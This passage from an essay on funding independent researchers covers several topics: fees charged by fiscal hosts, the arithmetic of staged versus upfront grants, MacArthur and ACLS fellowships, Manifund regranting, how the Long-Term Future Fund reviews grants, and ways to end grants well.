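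According to RIIS 2.0, three board members decided to resign and dissolve the original institute. In a mailing-list discussion, *RI grant funding , summary financials and closing accounts* (2025), a former member claimed that at least two grant holders could not access their money. This claim is unverified, but any host can close. A funder can limit the damage by paying the host in instalments and specifying in the contract where unspent money goes if the host shuts down.

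It is less clear whether IGDORE can still handle grants. Di Maio (2025), a member, wrote in *And what is happening at IGDORE?* that its founder had stepped down from the board and one of its directors had left. That is one person's account, so a funder should get IGDORE's current services and fees in writing.

IGDORE's *Code of Research Conduct* also requires members to make their research articles openly available and to provide, on request, the data needed to check a publication. These rules are good for most research, but a biologist who might discover something dangerous should agree on exceptions before joining.

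Fees vary widely. Open Science Labs, which works with other bodies that manage money for research projects, lists one that takes 10% of incoming funds and another that takes 30%. A funder would have to pay the first about $111,000, or the second about $143,000, to leave a researcher with $100,000. The second figure is close to the $150,000 that the same researcher would cost at an organisation with overheads like those of Rethink Priorities, and there the researcher would also have colleagues.

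### One payment or two

Grant length is harder to settle, because a long grant gives the researcher security and a short one lets the funder stop paying for work that is going badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of research costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of producing a result worth 3 units. A funder that pays for the whole year upfront gets 0.9 units on average.

It could instead pay a third of the money, review the work after four months and renew 40% of the grants. If it never turns away a project that would have succeeded, it still gets an average of 0.9 units, but the average cost falls to

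$33,333 + 0.4 × $66,667 = $60,000

The funder now gets 1.5 units per $100,000 instead of 0.9. The 40% of projects it renews include all the future successes, so each renewed project has a 75% chance of succeeding, and the remaining $66,667 buys 2.25 units on average. This is a good reason for the LTFF's higher bar for renewals. A first grant partly pays for finding out whether a project is promising, and the funder should know by the time of the renewal.

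But each grantee starts work knowing they will probably lose their income in four months. They may pick a project that will look good by then, or spend the third month applying for jobs. If this insecurity cuts output by 40%, the funder gets 0.54 units for $60,000, which is again 0.9 per $100,000, so the advantage disappears. A loss that large is possible for ambitious work, judging by how well HHMI's scientists did with long, tolerant funding, though the funding terms may not explain all of their success.

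Mistakes at the review reduce the advantage further. If the funder rejects a quarter of the projects that would have succeeded and renews weaker ones in their place, a 20% fall in output makes the two methods equal. If four months is too early to judge and the funder is in effect choosing at random, it gets only 0.36 units for its $60,000, or 0.6 per $100,000. That is worse than paying for the whole year, even if insecurity does no harm. Staged payment is therefore a poor choice for a theorist who may have nothing to show until the tenth month, but a much better one for an engineer who can produce a working prototype in the second.

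A funder can make staged payment less frightening by promising an extra month's pay to anyone it doesn't renew. Since 60% of grantees would receive about $8,300 each, this adds $5,000 to the average cost of a grant. Assuming the funder misses no successes, the promise is worth the money if it reduces the loss of output from 40% to less than 35%.

### Fellowships and regrants in 2026

Programmes outside AI safety make very different choices about financial security. The MacArthur Foundation's "genius" fellowships are the most generous. Each of the 20 winners in 2026 gets $800,000 with no strings attached, paid quarterly over five years (Greenberg, 2026, *Many 2026 'Genius' Fellows Have Ties to Higher Ed*). Winners don't have to earn each instalment, so they avoid the insecurity of staged grants. More than half have ties to a college or university.

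The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly organisations, runs two contrasting programmes in the humanities and social sciences. Its main programme supports 6 to 12 months of research and writing (ACLS, 2026). Independent scholars, adjunct faculty and people with heavy teaching duties receive an additional stipend, which may be a sensible allowance for what a good university post would provide. The Leading Edge programme, according to ACLS, places people with recent doctorates in non-profits for two years and offers them access to health insurance, mentoring and money for training.

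| Programme | Money for each person | Length | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur fellowship | $800,000 | Five years | Recipient's choice |
| ACLS fellowship | Up to $60,000, plus $3,000 to $6,000 for independent scholars and some others | 6 to 12 months | Independent or at an institution |
| ACLS Leading Edge | Up to $146,000, plus up to $3,000 a year for training | Two years | Host non-profit |

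Long, unconditional support is easiest to justify for people who have already done remarkable work. MacArthur makes only 20 awards a year, and offering its terms to someone with Karl's record would be reckless. The choice between ACLS's two programmes is closer to a longtermist funder's choice between a project grant and a place in an organisation.

Regranting in AI safety, in which part-time grantmakers each decide how to spend a budget, takes almost the opposite approach to a five-year fellowship. According to Manifund, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. With another $2 million, Manifund would give 10 to 15 people starting budgets of $100,000 each, then give more to those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others starting budgets of $50,000. It asks donors to contribute 5% to its running costs.

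Manifund mainly argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A specialist may know two or three excellent people whom no foundation has noticed, but no one knows fifty such people. Giving many people grant budgets is also easier to expand than a foundation's staff, and Manifund can test each person with a small budget first. This approach would be especially useful for funding independent researchers, whose ability is often visible only to the few people who have worked with them.

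The weakness is that a grant based on one person's enthusiasm gets less scrutiny, and specialists tend to know the people they fund. One regrantor gave $50,000 to an organisation that her employer had been working with. She disclosed this publicly, which is an advantage of an open platform, but disclosure doesn't provide a second opinion on the grant.

Regranting doesn't necessarily send most of the money to individuals. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million, an average of about $13,700. The eight projects that received the most, $1.1 million in total, were all organisations, teams or programmes. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had wanted to use his budget for individuals studying scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals, but he gave $25,000, about half of what remained, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs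 LessWrong.

Individuals did get smaller amounts, including $32,000 for a three-month career transition and $38,000 for general career support. Some regrantors effectively paid in stages. Hobbhahn gave $10,000 in August 2025 and another $10,000 in September towards three months of software work. Joel Becker paid AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, a total of $72,000 in four payments over six months. A regrantor who follows the work closely can do this with very little paperwork. The researcher still needs to know whether another payment is likely, and a regrantor who has nearly run out of money should say so.

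### What to write down at the start

The Long-Term Future Fund required all grantees to report how they had spent their money. When someone applied for a renewal, the fund's managers looked at the work in detail and asked whether it had gone well and whether working independently was still the grantee's best option. Otherwise, they looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly, because most grants were too small to justify more. One manager wanted to evaluate a selection more systematically. The managers would learn the most from grants they had disagreed about, but evaluating grants that donors had criticised would do more to hold the fund accountable.

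The fund's scores from −5 to +5 could help with this. Suppose five managers give one project 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and another 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Both average 2.6, just enough for funding. If projects like the first do better over the years, the fund should give more weight to enthusiastic managers, and if projects like the second do, it should look for agreement. The fund would have no results for projects that one manager loved and the others strongly opposed, because their averages were too low for funding. It could learn about those only by deliberately making a few such grants or by following the applicants it rejected.

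The managers had doubts about formal forecasts. Habryka had tried hard to use them in his work on LessWrong, but a useful set usually took him at least 5 to 10 hours. He also found that five people who readily disagree are slow to settle on a precise question. At an assumed $100 an hour, ten hours would cost $1,000, which is hard to justify for a $20,000 grant. Another manager was keener to try quick forecasts for perhaps half the grants.

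A participant suggested the simpler question of whether a trusted outsider who was likely to follow the project anyway would rate it at least 7 out of 10 in a year's time. The rating takes a few minutes and comes from someone other than the funder. Its main drawback is that the outsider may rate a likeable grantee generously, so they should give reasons too.

Whatever form it takes, the record should be clear enough for an outside reviewer like Sempere to use. For Ines, the funder could write half a page:

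- It expects about 1.76 units from the year, and thinks she had a 10% chance of finding a job otherwise.
- A good result would be a finished draft that the specialist who has used her earlier work would use again. An outstanding one would change what other researchers decide to work on.
- A useful failure would be a clear explanation of why the approach doesn't work, with enough detail to stop someone else from repeating it.
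- After a year the specialist will rate the work, including anything unpublished. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance of a rating of at least 7.

The funder should share the description of success with Ines and ask her to update it if she changes topic. Otherwise a later reviewer may mark her down for abandoning a plan she was right to abandon.

### When a grant seems to be going wrong

An employer sees a researcher every week, but a funder may notice only that a report is late. Most warning signs have an innocent explanation, which the funder can usually find by asking one specific question.

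| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing published | The work is sensitive, under review or posted somewhere obscure | A private draft, or a call with someone who has read it |
| A late or very short report | Illness, family trouble or dislike of forms | A 20-minute conversation instead |
| Several changes of topic | The researcher tested weak ideas quickly and dropped them | The reason for dropping each one |
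| Only reading notes at the halfway point | The problem takes a long time to learn | The question the reading has made more precise |
| No recent contact with the mentor | The mentor is too busy | The mentor's own account, and perhaps a replacement |
| Money left unspent | Experiments cost less than expected or started late | A revised budget |
| Applications for jobs | The researcher is using a bridge grant as intended | The date when they expect to hear |

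A single warning sign shouldn't count for much. A researcher with no draft, no contact with the mentor and a new topic every month is more worrying, particularly if they can't say what they learned from the old topics. Even then, the funder should first offer help, such as a better mentor or a smaller project. Ending the grant makes sense when the researcher no longer has a plan they believe in, or when they have misused the money.

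More reporting isn't always useful. If a researcher spends three days on each monthly report, that takes 36 days a year, about 15% of their working time. A short call every two months, with written reports only at the halfway point and the end, would usually tell the funder more. The LTFF's managers couldn't do even this for every grantee. One manager wanted closer involvement with around 10% of applications, mostly from organisations that would depend heavily on the fund.

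### Ending well

Merely allowing grantees to stop early and return the rest of their money gives them little reason to do so. If Ines decides after six months that her project is hopeless, she loses $50,000 by admitting it, money she could keep by carrying on half-heartedly. The contract could let anyone who stops keep a month's pay while they look for work. Ines would then keep about $8,300 and the funder would recover about $41,700. The funder should also promise that stopping for a good reason won't count against a later application, since many grantees care more about their reputation with funders than about the money.

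Other endings need preparation while the researcher still has an income. A funder can introduce the grantee to employers two or three months before the money runs out, write an honest reference, and pay for a trip to meet a possible team. Job applications are part of the work on a bridge grant, and the contract should allow the researcher to do them during paid time. If a job offer arrives in the eighth month, the grantee should be free to take it and return the rest of the grant.

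Some projects need a different funder. The LTFF sometimes passed applications on to other funders, with permission, but it had no systematic programme for this in 2020. One manager considered holding demonstration days, like those where new companies present their work to investors, but wasn't sure there were enough potential funders to make them worthwhile. There are more funders now, so the idea looks more promising. If the grantee agrees, a funder that isn't renewing a grant should tell the next funder why, so that a lack of money isn't mistaken for a poor opinion of the work.

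A few independent projects grow into organisations. ChinaTalk, which covers China and technology, was run part-time on $35,000 a year when it got its first outside funding through Manifund. Grants of $38,000 let its founder do less paid consulting, and it now has five full-time staff. Growth makes sense when other people already want to join and the work needs them. It makes much less sense as a reward for good research, because the researcher may be a poor manager and will have less time to think.

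A funder can also give a researcher more support without asking them to found an organisation. When someone asked the managers how they would spend $1 billion, Habryka's first idea was to give at least $10 million to each of the 20 people doing the best work on the long-term future, so that each could build an "exoskeleton" around themselves. On a normal budget, a funder might pay for a part-time assistant and an engineer for six months. If the researcher enjoys leading them, the obvious next step is a small organisation.

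A grantee that grows into an organisation will probably need a different funder. Habryka didn't think the Long-Term Future Fund could evaluate a group with a budget of $1 million a year well enough to keep funding it. Before anyone leaves another job to join, a funder that helps a grantee hire people should therefore find out who might pay the new staff in the second year.
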